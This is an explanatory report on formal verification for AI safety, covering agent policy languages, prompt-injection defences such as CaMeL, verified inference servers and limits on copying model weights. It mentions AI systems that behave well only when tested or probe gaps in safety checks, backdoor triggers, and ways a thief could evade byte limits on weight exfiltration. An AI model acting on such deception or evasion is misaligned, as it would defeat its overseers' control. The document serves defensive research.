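| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
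| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: fuzzing | 10: a proven bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier still tests the system, but a formula shows how much of the range of possible situations remains untested. Level 9 requires a proven upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure. The Signal proofs are at about this level, since they are far too long for anyone to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people only need to understand the small program that checks them.

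An inaccurate world model weakens the guarantee, by an amount that can be calculated in a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. This supports the suggestion to let an AI system run for a limited period and then verify it again before it continues. Critics doubt that anyone can build accurate enough world models for the most important cases.

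### The argument that testing is not enough

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also give a model a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger and can be extremely hard for testers to find.

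They also argue that test results apply only to conditions like those of the test. Even under identical conditions, a million miles without a failure is weak evidence that a self-driving car fails less than once in a million miles, since a car that fails once every 500,000 miles on average still has about a 14% chance of passing. Conditions also change. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. An AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then, and a powerful one will create situations that nobody has tested.

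These are good arguments against relying on tests alone, but they don't show that the alternative is achievable. A world model also rests on assumptions that may fail when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. They also compare AI to bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s. Better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory in general more than it supports formal proof, and an AI system, unlike a bridge, might look for gaps in the calculations meant to keep it safe. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend funding both tests and formal guarantees.

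### Proving the parts around the model

A narrower aim is to prove properties of the ordinary software and hardware around an AI model rather than the model itself. Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow, a deliberately small agent framework. Their method can cover harms that consist of a recognisable action, such as opening an unauthorised network connection, copying out model weights, making an irreversible payment or tampering with a monitoring system. It can't cover deception or false statements. For example, an agent that is allowed to email customers can lie to them in those emails.

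People don't have to trust the AI model or its training, but they still have to trust the policy, the match between the modelled actions and their real effects, the verification software, and a small piece of code that passes the AI's choices to the framework.

On Dalrymple and colleagues' scales, this kind of work does well on the proof and the world model by accepting a weaker specification. The proof is at about level 9, and it needs almost no world model because it covers only actions, not their consequences. The specification is only at level 3, a set of handwritten rules for limited properties, so people have to work out in advance which actions could lead to harm.

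This narrower aim is also closer to what experts considered possible in 2025. That April, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to identify research priorities for AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from the meeting, concluded that current models and methods did not allow strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable AI systems of the time. It added that further work might change this, and that guarantees can apply to only some modules of a system. Supporters of the idea helped plan the document, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had also co-written *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

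Proofs have become much easier to produce since then, but the specifications and world models are still missing. In August 2026, Dantas and colleagues found no approach to verifying agents' plans that was logically sound, complete and scalable, captured what people meant, and left the agent useful.

### How specialists rated verification

Between December 2024 and March 2025, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI safety and security research from 1 to 5. *Importance* meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. *Tractability* meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Respondents rated only the areas they knew, so each score averages a small number of ratings. The survey ranked the 76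 areas with enough answers by the product of their average importance and tractability scores.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Respondents | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 | 4 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 | 31 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 | 45 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 | 54 |

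The survey's description of "verifiable and robust AI architectures" includes Guaranteed Safe AI. The area's average scores were middling, but respondents disagreed about it more than about any other area. The variance of its tractability scores was 2.97, a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on a scale four points wide. With a spread that large, most respondents cannot have chosen scores near the middle, so some must have thought the area very promising and others nearly hopeless.

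The low rank of "formal verification of AI systems" applies mainly to the hardest version of the task. The specialists surveyed read a description about proving properties of AI models and algorithms, such as resistance to hostile inputs. Weight security was a separate item, and O'Brien and colleagues did not ask whether proofs could contribute to it. The specialists also answered before AI systems were doing most of the proof writing, so the tractability scores may now be too low for targets that already have a clear specification.

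## Can rules on what an AI agent may do be proved to hold?

Cloud computing companies faced a version of this problem before AI agents existed. Their customers have to set rules for which employees and programs may use which data, and a mistake can expose private information. Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, so that a solver could work out in advance what a set of rules allows. AWS now also uses Cedar for rules on what AI agents may do.

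### Checking a request against a policy

A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action under certain conditions. As *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and no policy forbids it. It therefore refuses any request that no policy covers.

An agent acts by calling *tools*, functions that do things such as issue a refund or send an email. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a system in which each call first goes to a gateway between the agent and its tools. Suppose a shop's agent tries to refund $80 to a gold-tier customer. The gateway gives Cedar the customer's tier, the name of the tool and the amount, and forwards the call only if Cedar allows it. The model chooses the amount and may get it wrong, but the tier comes from a login token that the model can't change.

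AWS applies formal methods to both the Cedar language and the policies written in it. *Cedar* (2024) reports that AWS modelled the language in Lean and proved important properties of its design. The program that runs is written in Rust, and AWS checks it against the model by testing rather than proof, according to *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023). The seL4 proof goes further because it covers the kernel's C code.

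Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, so a tool can translate any set of policies exactly into a formula for an SMT solver. To compare two versions of a policy, the solver searches for a request that one version allows and the other refuses. If there is none, the versions are equivalent. In an AWS example, a shop blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition so that the block applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The analysis shows that the new policy is more permissive despite the extra condition, since an order for 73 limited-edition items now goes through. The analysis also finds policies that can never apply, such as one for customers in both the gold and platinum tiers.

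These results hold for every possible request. As with PocketFlow, they protect the tools only if the agent can't bypass the gateway, which depends partly on isolation by the operating system.

### One rule written in three ways

Suppose an agent may read customer records and send email, but no record may reach an address outside the company. For simplicity, each email has one recipient.

As an access rule, this becomes "permit an email only if the address belongs to the company". A solver can prove that the policy allows no email to an outside address. However, Cedar checks only the current request, which doesn't show where the text of an email came from. The rule therefore has to block all email to outside addresses, including a note to a supplier about a meeting.

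An information-flow rule attaches a list of permitted readers to each piece of data, and the list stays with the data when the agent copies it. If the agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result. For example, a company might let only its employees read customer records, and let the agent email text only to people permitted to read it. The agent could then email a supplier, but it couldn't quote a customer record in the email. Keeping the lists accurate is difficult because anything a language model writes may depend on anything it has read.

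A temporal rule is about the order of actions. In temporal logic, with G meaning "at every point from now on", it is:

G (read_record → G ¬send_outside)

Under this rule, an agent that has read a record may never again send email to an outside address. Enforcing it requires only a log of tool calls, with no labels on the data. The rule blocks emails containing the record even if the agent has completely reworded it, but it also blocks harmless messages.

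| What the agent does | Access rule | Information-flow rule | Temporal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails a record to an outside address | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Emails a supplier about a meeting, having read no records | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Reads a record, then emails a supplier about an unrelated meeting | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |
| Orders a part from a supplier because a record mentions a fault | Blocks | Allows, if labels follow only copied text | Blocks |
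| Sends outside a report that an earlier session compiled from records | Blocks | Blocks, if the report kept its labels | Allows, if the log covers one session |
| Emails a record to a colleague, who forwards it outside | Allows | Allows | Allows |

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with rules about an agent's earlier actions. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, each condition is limited to one session and the previous 24 hours. These rules also have to account for actions still in progress. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives the example of a $5,000 limit on transfers, which has to count transfers when the agent requests them because a total of completed transfers leaves out any under way.

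InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on Dogwood's temporal conditions, so a company that adds them can enforce more kinds of rule but prove less about its policies.

### CaMeL and information flow

Google DeepMind's CaMeL uses information-flow rules against *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in a web page or an email take control of an agent. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a meeting time to a supplier who wrote that morning:

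1. A *privileged* model, which sees the user's request but not the inbox, writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. The plan is to read the inbox, find the supplier's address and send the message.
2. A *quarantined* model reads the inbox and returns the address. It has no tools, so a hidden instruction can at most make it return the wrong address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers.
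4. Before each tool call, a short Python function checks these labels and allows or refuses the call. If the text of the email is private and the address isn't among its permitted readers, the email doesn't go out.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, and completes about as many tasks as before.

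No part of CaMeL has a machine-checked proof. Its protection depends on the design, the interpreter and the handwritten policies being correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python, such as errors that redirect a program, make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. Language models still write the plan and extract the values, so the agent can also fail when no one is attacking it.

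CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, proves properties of the plan before it runs. It turns the plan into a finite-state machine, and a model checker tests whether the machine satisfies temporal rules. The machine can leave a loop after any number of iterations, regardless of when the real program would. As in abstract interpretation, this approximation can cause false alarms but doesn't hide violations. If the check fails, the privileged model gets the counterexample and revises the plan.

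Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent on a computer security team. One plan cut a computer off from the network without approval, and another opened an incident ticket but never closed it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows that temporal rules can catch additional failures but doesn't show how common those failures are.

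CaMeL and CaMeLoT were also compared on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. In 22 cases, the plan didn't do what the user wanted under either system. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL uses facts available only at runtime, such as who can currently read a file. CaMeLoT therefore leaves rules about readers to CaMeL, so it can't prove in advance that a plan obeys the information-flow version of the email rule.

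### VeriGuard, AgentSpec and FormalJudge

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies proof to the code that decides whether an agent's action is allowed. The process starts with a request in ordinary language, such as a ban on emails to non-company addresses. A language model writes a Python function to enforce the ban, along with a contract. The contract might require the function to return "deny" if the list of recipients contains an outside address. A program verifier called Nagini then proves that the function meets the contract for every list.

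At runtime, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the list. In an example from VeriGuard's instructions, the text identifies one recipient only by name, but the extracted list includes an email address for that person. If the model guesses an address wrongly, the verified function still applies its rules correctly, but to the wrong recipient. AWS's gateway avoids this problem by taking the arguments directly from the tool call.

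Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which contains attacks on agents in ten settings. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, 51.9% of attacks succeeded when there was no defence. With VeriGuard, none succeeded, and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks. A language model that judged each action also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When they added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The results therefore support using precise policy code, but they can't show what the proof adds for inputs outside the benchmark.

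*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) enforces rules without proving anything about them. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when a household robot is about to pour water, a rule might check whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, and stop the robot if it isn't. The robot can then water a plant but not a laptop. In tests, such rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, and the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Other rules caught over 90% of risky programs that a coding agent tried to run. Wang and colleagues had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so unfamiliar risks would probably be harder to catch. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robot's rules from examples, the rules missed about 29% of the hazards.

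*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng et al., 2026) checks the record of what an agent did. In its example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel from the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750, but the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on 15 March. A language model breaks the request into constraints and helps to extract the facts from the record. Dafny, a language for verified programs, and the SMT solver Z3 then show that the trip is within budget but the hotel booking starts on the wrong date.

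With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, FormalJudge's verdicts on one safety benchmark matched the reference answers 72% to 84% of the time, depending on which model the agent used. The same judge scored 53% to 72% when it gave its verdict directly. The reference answers were the majority vote of three models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5 itself. It is unclear how much the formal proof contributes to the gain. Once the facts are fixed values, ordinary code can check whether 750 is at most 800, so much of the gain may come from dividing the question into smaller ones. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model.

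| System | What a proof covers | What a language model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Properties of the language's design, and what a set of policies allows | The arguments of a tool call, and sometimes the draft policy |
| CaMeL | Nothing | The plan, and values taken from untrusted text |
| CaMeLoT | Whether a finite model of the plan obeys temporal rules | The plan, and sometimes the rules |
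| VeriGuard | Whether the policy function meets its contract | The function, the contract and the function's inputs |
| AgentSpec | Nothing | In some tests, the rules |
| FormalJudge | Whether the extracted facts satisfy the constraints | The constraints and some of the facts |

### From ordinary language to a formal rule

The email rule needs clarifying before anyone can formalise it. Customers have outside addresses, so the rule as written stops the agent from sending customers their own invoices. Only the company can decide whether to allow those emails and whether a monthly sales total counts as a customer record.

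When a model formalises requirements, software can at least ensure that the result is well formed. In CaMeLoT, the model chooses from ten kinds of requirement, such as "b is allowed only after a", and ordinary code converts the choice into temporal logic. On the 97 AgentDojo tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed only valid requirements, but it identified exactly the right actions in only 87.6% of tasks. When it wrote formulas directly, only one of 494 was invalid. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and newer models may well understand the tasks better.

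AWS also lets a model draft Cedar policies from ordinary language. The software checks that each draft refers to real tools, and the solver looks for policies that allow everything or nothing. If an administrator asks for a refund limit of $100 and the model writes $1,000, the policy passes both checks. VeriGuard prompts the user to resolve ambiguities, but when no user is available it uses the most plausible reading. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that users must still confirm that the formal constraints match their intent.

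A mistake in a rule is easier to deal with than a mistake in the facts it is applied to. People can review a rule before anyone relies on it, and one review covers every later use. If a model extracts the facts at runtime, it can make a new mistake at every action, usually with nobody checking. So it is reasonable to let a model draft the rules, but ordinary software should supply the facts wherever it can.

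### What NIST's proof rules out

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of safeguards withstands every *adversarial prompt*, a prompt designed to make an AI system break its operator's rules. If the proof applied to every kind of rule, nobody could prove that the email rule holds.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. Vassilev assumes that a prompt can be any string of any length, so that infinitely many prompts are unacceptable. A safeguard is a *checker*, which accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument then goes as follows:

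1. Take the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one of them, however large n is. A program could then try every prompt with every possible proof and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts the statement.
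3. Storing n takes only about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. For large n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
4. This short program outputs a prompt that only longer programs can output, which is a contradiction. So there are true statements of this kind that the checker can never verify.

A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of prompts. It assumes that there are far fewer safeguards than possible adversarial prompts.

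The argument above doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful, and a safeguard can block a prompt without proving anything about it. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt would stop all adversarial prompts, though it would be useless. Vassilev also cites better evidence for the conclusion, a large public competition in which attacks on agents almost always succeeded. That is enough to justify NIST's advice to keep searching for adversarial prompts, update the safeguards and limit the damage when they fail.

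The gateway checks the email rule by comparing the address in a tool call with the company's own domain. The result is the same whatever prompt led to the call, so the gateway doesn't need to recognise adversarial prompts. Gödel's theorem is also compatible with proofs of many useful statements, including those about seL4.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a limit that is more relevant to agents. Suppose an agent writes a program, and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code whether it may run. For example, the program might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and perform a forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. The paper shows that if every approval needs evidence that a machine can check, no set of rules approves all the safe programs and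 none of the unsafe ones.

The limit depends on the type of rule. If a program breaks a rule of the form "never do X", anyone watching it will eventually see the violation. Confidentiality is harder to check because it requires the program's whole public output to be the same whatever the secret is. For confidentiality and for "answer every request eventually", no general method can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance.

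Practical systems get around the limit by solving easier problems. A gateway checks each action before it happens, so it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. It can't make an agent close a ticket, but CaMeLoT can prove that a plan closes one, because it accepts only restricted plans and reduces them to finite-state machines. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from specially constructed programs, not typical ones.

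Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can still give guarantees if it doesn't have to judge every program correctly. It needs a checkable set of programs that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. For the email rule, this could be the set of programs that send email only to company addresses written directly into the code. The gatekeeper would reject some harmless programs, but it wouldn't need a proof of Goldbach's conjecture to decide.

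## Can proofs secure the software and chips that AI runs on?

A policy that forbids an agent from emailing customer records doesn't protect them if the agent can break into the operating system it runs on. The same infrastructure holds the model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole model and can remove its safeguards. An attacker could also alter the weights unnoticed, which would change the model's behaviour for all its users.

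People who want to use formal verification for AI safety often suggest starting with the software and chips that AI runs on, because much of this infrastructure resembles systems that others have already verified. A server that runs a language model has a kernel, a compiler, encrypted network connections and memory that many users share. Writing the proofs doesn't require understanding the neural network, because the server handles it only as a long list of numbers to multiply, add and keep secret.

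In June 2026 the US research institute RAND published a study that, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), set out to determine whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. A month later, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reported how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the needs of AI security as a whole. They ranked *confidential computing* (hardware that protects weights and data even while programs use them) fourth in importance, a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth, and formal verification of security properties ninth. None of these three was among the six areas they rated most cost-effective, and a shared library of security tools and guidance came first on that list.

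Some of the paper's authors stand to gain from its advice. One co-founded a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents, and Gekker and colleagues disclose that their recommendation on formal verification could expand the company's market. The participants chose the order, but researchers from Irregular, another security company with a commercial interest, helped design the interviews and the workshop.

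The infrastructure has several layers, and each can borrow from a different branch of verification:

| Layer | Borrowed method | Property to prove | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation between users | Kernel proofs, as for seL4 | No user's data reaches or affects another user | Proved for a kernel on one processor core; an aim for shared GPUs |
| Inference serving | Refinement, and proofs from fuzz tests | The server returns what the model's mathematics prescribes, without memory errors | First large project under way |
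| GPU code and compilers | Automatic race checking; verified compilers, as with CompCert | Threads don't interfere; machine code does what the source says | Tools handle many GPU programs; GPU compilers rely on testing |
| Network limits | Invariants; protocol proofs | At most B bytes leave; outsiders can't read or forge traffic | Simple limits are easy to prove; work on deployed network code has begun |
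| Audit logs | Cryptographic proofs | Nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed | Well understood for the log itself, less so for what goes into it |
| Accelerator chips | Equivalence checking | The circuit computes what the design specifies | Chip companies rely on it, but the checkers have had bugs |

### What Keystone is trying to prove

A company that offers a language model needs *inference* software, which takes in prompts from many users, runs the trained model on GPUs (processors that do thousands of calculations at once) and sends back the answers. Researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL began Keystone in 2026 to build a version of this software with machine-checked proofs. The call that funds Keystone also has a track for attacking what the other teams build, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

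Donaldson gives two reasons for choosing this target. First, businesses, governments and the public now depend on language models, so a flaw that lets an attacker shut down a server, or lets one customer's data leak to another through a shared GPU, could do serious damage. Second, inference has an unusually clean specification for such a large software system. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, computes the next token (a word or part of a word) as a fixed mathematical function of the weights and the tokens so far, whereas an operating system has to meet many separate requirements. If the server picks tokens partly at random, the specification can treat the random number as one more input.

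A program that computes this function in the most obvious way can be a few hundred lines long, but it would be far too slow to serve many customers. Donaldson names three of the optimisations that real servers use:

- *Paged attention*. For every token, the model computes intermediate results that it needs again for later tokens. The server stores them in blocks wherever memory is free and keeps a table of where each conversation's blocks are.
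- *Prefix caching*. If two prompts begin with the same text, the second reuses the blocks that the server computed for the first.
- *Continuous batching*. The GPU works on many requests together, and a new one joins as soon as another finishes.

Keystone's task is a refinement proof, like seL4's. The researchers have to show that the fast program always gives an answer that the simple one could have given.

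For example, suppose Ana and Ben work for the same company and their prompts begin with the same standard instructions, so their requests share one stored block. Ana's request finishes first, and the server wrongly marks the block as free and gives it to Carla, a customer from another company. Carla's data overwrites the block, and the rest of Ben's answer depends on Carla's prompt. Testers could easily miss this bug because it appears only when three requests overlap in a particular way. A proof that rules it out would need an invariant, for instance that every block has a counter equal to the number of active requests using it, and that the server frees a block only when the counter is 0.

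If the refinement theorem holds, it rules out this bug and any other that mixes one user's text into another's answer. The mathematical function takes only the weights, the user's own tokens and the random number as inputs, so Carla's prompt can't influence Ben's answer.

But the theorem covers only the content of the answers. Prefix caching speeds up a prompt if someone has recently sent the same text, so a customer could test a guess at a confidential document by submitting it and checking whether the reply is unusually fast. The server could also answer every prompt correctly while keeping a copy of it. Some companies promise not to keep copies, a policy called "zero data retention". *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company Dragos found evidence of privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests under such a promise.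 OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then removed 125 services from its list for zero-retention requests. Proving non-retention requires a separate theorem about everything the server writes to storage or sends elsewhere.

The refinement theorem also holds for whatever weights the server has loaded. If an intruder has replaced them, a verified server will correctly run the intruder's model. The server therefore has to check a cryptographic *hash* of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does, against a value the owner has signed. This check doesn't detect a backdoor that the model acquired in training, because the owner will have signed the backdoored weights.

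Loading a model's weights is a risk. In *AI Security at Scale*, Keys and Yuen describe memory-safety flaws in widely used inference software, including vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. A model file contains numbers such as the position, shape and block size of each table of weights, which the software turns into memory addresses. Each number can be valid on its own while the combination is dangerous. For example, a file might describe a table of 1,000 rows with 64 numbers each but contain only 50,000 numbers, so a program that trusts the description reads past the end of the data. Fuzz-test proofs like those Anthropic and Theorem produced for open-source libraries rule out this kind of error, so they would suit the part of the loader that runs on the CPU. GPU code would need a new system model.

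### Rounding and thousands of threads

Computers round the result of almost every calculation with fractions, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice in a row therefore leaves the number unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding the 2 gives 16,777,218.

A GPU splits long sums among many threads, and the order in which it combines the parts can depend on how many requests are in the batch. The same prompt may then get slightly different next-token scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet. If two tokens almost tie, this difference can change which one the server picks, and therefore the text that follows.

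So no real server computes exactly the function in the clean specification. One remedy is to prove an error bound. If every computed score is within ε of the exact one, a token that leads by more than 2ε in exact arithmetic also leads in the server's arithmetic. With ε = 0.01, a token with an exact score of 5.30 always beats one with 5.25, but either token could win if the second has an exact score of 5.29, so the theorem has to allow both outcomes.

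The other remedy is to fix the order of every operation and prove that the server's result is correct to the last bit. The resulting theorem is much stronger, but fixing the order can slow the computation, and the specification now includes details of one implementation. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud et al., 2026), which takes a similar approach, won the best poster award at a leading security conference in May 2026.

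The choice also affects isolation. If Ben's rounding errors depend on who else is in the batch, so does his answer, even if only through near ties. The theorem that his answer doesn't depend on other users is then false until someone fixes the order of operations or weakens the claim.

Donaldson found an extreme case of the rounding problem in computer graphics. The specification for the programs that draw images on a GPU allows numerical precision to vary so much, to suit many kinds of chip, that no single image is the correct one. Donaldson concluded that nobody could verify a compiler against such a specification, and instead tested the compiler by rewriting a program in ways that shouldn't change the picture, running both versions on the same GPU and looking for a visible difference.

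Concurrency is the other complication. A *data race* occurs when two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. In 2011 Donaldson's group at Imperial, with colleagues at Microsoft Research, started work on GPUVerify, a tool that proves GPU programs free of data races. Many of these programs coordinate their threads only with barriers, points where threads wait for one another. If such a program has no races, it gives the same result whatever order its threads run in, so the tool can analyse a single order as long as it also checks for races.

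Checking thousands of threads would still be impractical, but a race always involves just two, so it is enough to consider an arbitrary pair i and j with i ≠ j. Suppose each thread writes only to the memory slot with its own number. Threads i and j then use different slots, so the program has no races for any number of threads. If each thread also reads the next slot, thread 3 may read slot 4 while thread 4 is writing to it, and the proof fails.

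GPUVerify handled most programs in the public benchmark collections and found several real races, but its running time was hard to predict. It also gives false alarms when the absence of a race depends on values that other threads have written, because it ignores the details of what those threads do. Paged attention may be awkward to verify for a similar reason. Its memory locations come from a table that changes while the server runs, so the proof about the GPU program needs facts about the software that maintains the table.

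A complete server also runs its scheduler, its network code and perhaps dozens of GPUs at the same time. The seL4 proofs cover one processor core and the fuzz-test proofs cover one thread, so Keystone has to go well beyond both. Donaldson expects AI to help a great deal with writing and repairing proofs. He is less sure that it can help automatic methods such as model checking, because even a capable AI can't reduce the number of states a system has. Keystone therefore relies on proof assistants. Donaldson has so far described the project's aims but not its results.

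### GPU compilers and chips

When Donaldson gave talks about GPUVerify, people often asked whether anyone could trust the GPU compiler. The driver for each machine's GPU compiles the program when it runs, so a developer can't easily anticipate or work around the compiler's mistakes. Donaldson's group tested these compilers with random programs and found more than 50 bugs in those for OpenCL, a language for general calculations on GPUs. In graphics, the group found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver it tried. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs, the kind of leak that isolation between users should prevent.

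One way to remove this risk is to verify the compiler, as in CompCert. Another is to prove properties of the compiled code, as Anthropic and Theorem did for the open-source libraries. Either way, researchers need a mathematical description of the GPU's instructions, but much of the software around commercial GPUs is closed.

Chip designers already depend on formal methods. A designer often starts with a model of the chip in a language like C, and an *equivalence checker* tries to prove that the detailed circuit description gives the same outputs as the model. Companies trust these tools enough to approve designs for manufacture based on their results.

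Donaldson and colleagues tested commercial equivalence checkers on complicated designs constructed to be equivalent to trivial ones. Sometimes a checker wrongly reported a difference and displayed an incorrect output value for the design. The researchers could then often get it to prove that the design produced this value. This is more serious than rejecting a good design, which wastes time, because a false proof can let a faulty chip into production. The vendors have since confirmed and fixed the bugs. AI accelerators are also much larger than the chip that Hickey's agents helped to design, which was itself only partly verified.

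### Copying a terabyte of weights at a gigabyte a day

Suppose a data centre holds 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of model weights, and a verified limiter based on the byte-limit invariant lets out at most 1 gigabyte a day. A thief would need at least 1,000 days to copy all the weights. If the company replaces its model every six months, the thief can copy at most about 18% of the weights before the model is out of date, and the security staff have half a year to notice the theft.

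The thief may not need all those bytes, though, and may not have to send them through the limiter. In general, the theft takes

T = pW / (k(B + u)) days,

where W is the size of the weights, p is the share that the thief needs, k is how many times smaller compression makes it, B is the daily limit, and u is the number of bytes a day that leave by routes missing from the system model. The proof guarantees only B.

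| Situation | Bytes to send | Bytes per day | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | 1 TB | 1 GB | 1,000 days |
| The thief stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 | 250 GB | 1 GB | 250 days |
| The thief needs only a 2 GB add-on | 2 GB | 1 GB | 2 days |
| The limit applies separately to each of 100 servers | 1 TB | 100 GB | 10 days |
| The model omits a link that carries 10 gigabits per second | 1 TB | 108 TB | 13 minutes |

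Storing weights in fewer bits usually makes a model somewhat worse, but a thief may accept that. The add-on case is realistic because companies often adapt a public model by training a small set of extra weights, and anyone can download the public model. The case with 100 servers is a mistake in the specification, because the owner wanted a limit for the whole site but the theorem covers one machine.

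The limit must also leave room for legitimate traffic. At roughly 4 bytes per token, 1 gigabyte a day is about 250 million tokens, which is plenty for a government office or a company's own researchers. A public service whose 100 million users each receive 1,000 tokens a day sends out 400 gigabytes daily, and under a limit that high an attacker could extract the full weights in two and a half days. A cap on total bytes therefore suits sites with few users.

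A proof like Keystone's could make the cap much more effective. A thief who controls the server's software has to send the weights out disguised as answers. If all output has to be exactly the text that the model's function prescribes, with random numbers that the server can't choose, the thief can't hide the weights in it. Suppose rounding errors still leave a free choice between two tokens at one position in a hundred. Each choice can carry one bit, so 250 million tokens a day can carry 2.5 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. At that rate, sending the terabyte would take more than 8,000 years.

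Even this wouldn't stop a customer from collecting the answers and training a rival model to imitate them. A byte limit also doesn't protect the methods a company uses to build its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

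In the calculation above, a route that the system model leaves out does by far the most damage. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design that addresses this problem by having as few routes as possible. The design is for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels RAND defined in 2024, which requires protecting models from the most capable nation states.

The design divides the data centre into strictly separate areas and connects them with *data diodes*, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back even if the software fails. Diodes can't remove the outgoing channel, because the data centre has to receive prompts and send answers, but they make that channel easier to find and limit. RAND adds formally verified protocols for communication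 between the areas and recommends leaving out every feature the facility doesn't need, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

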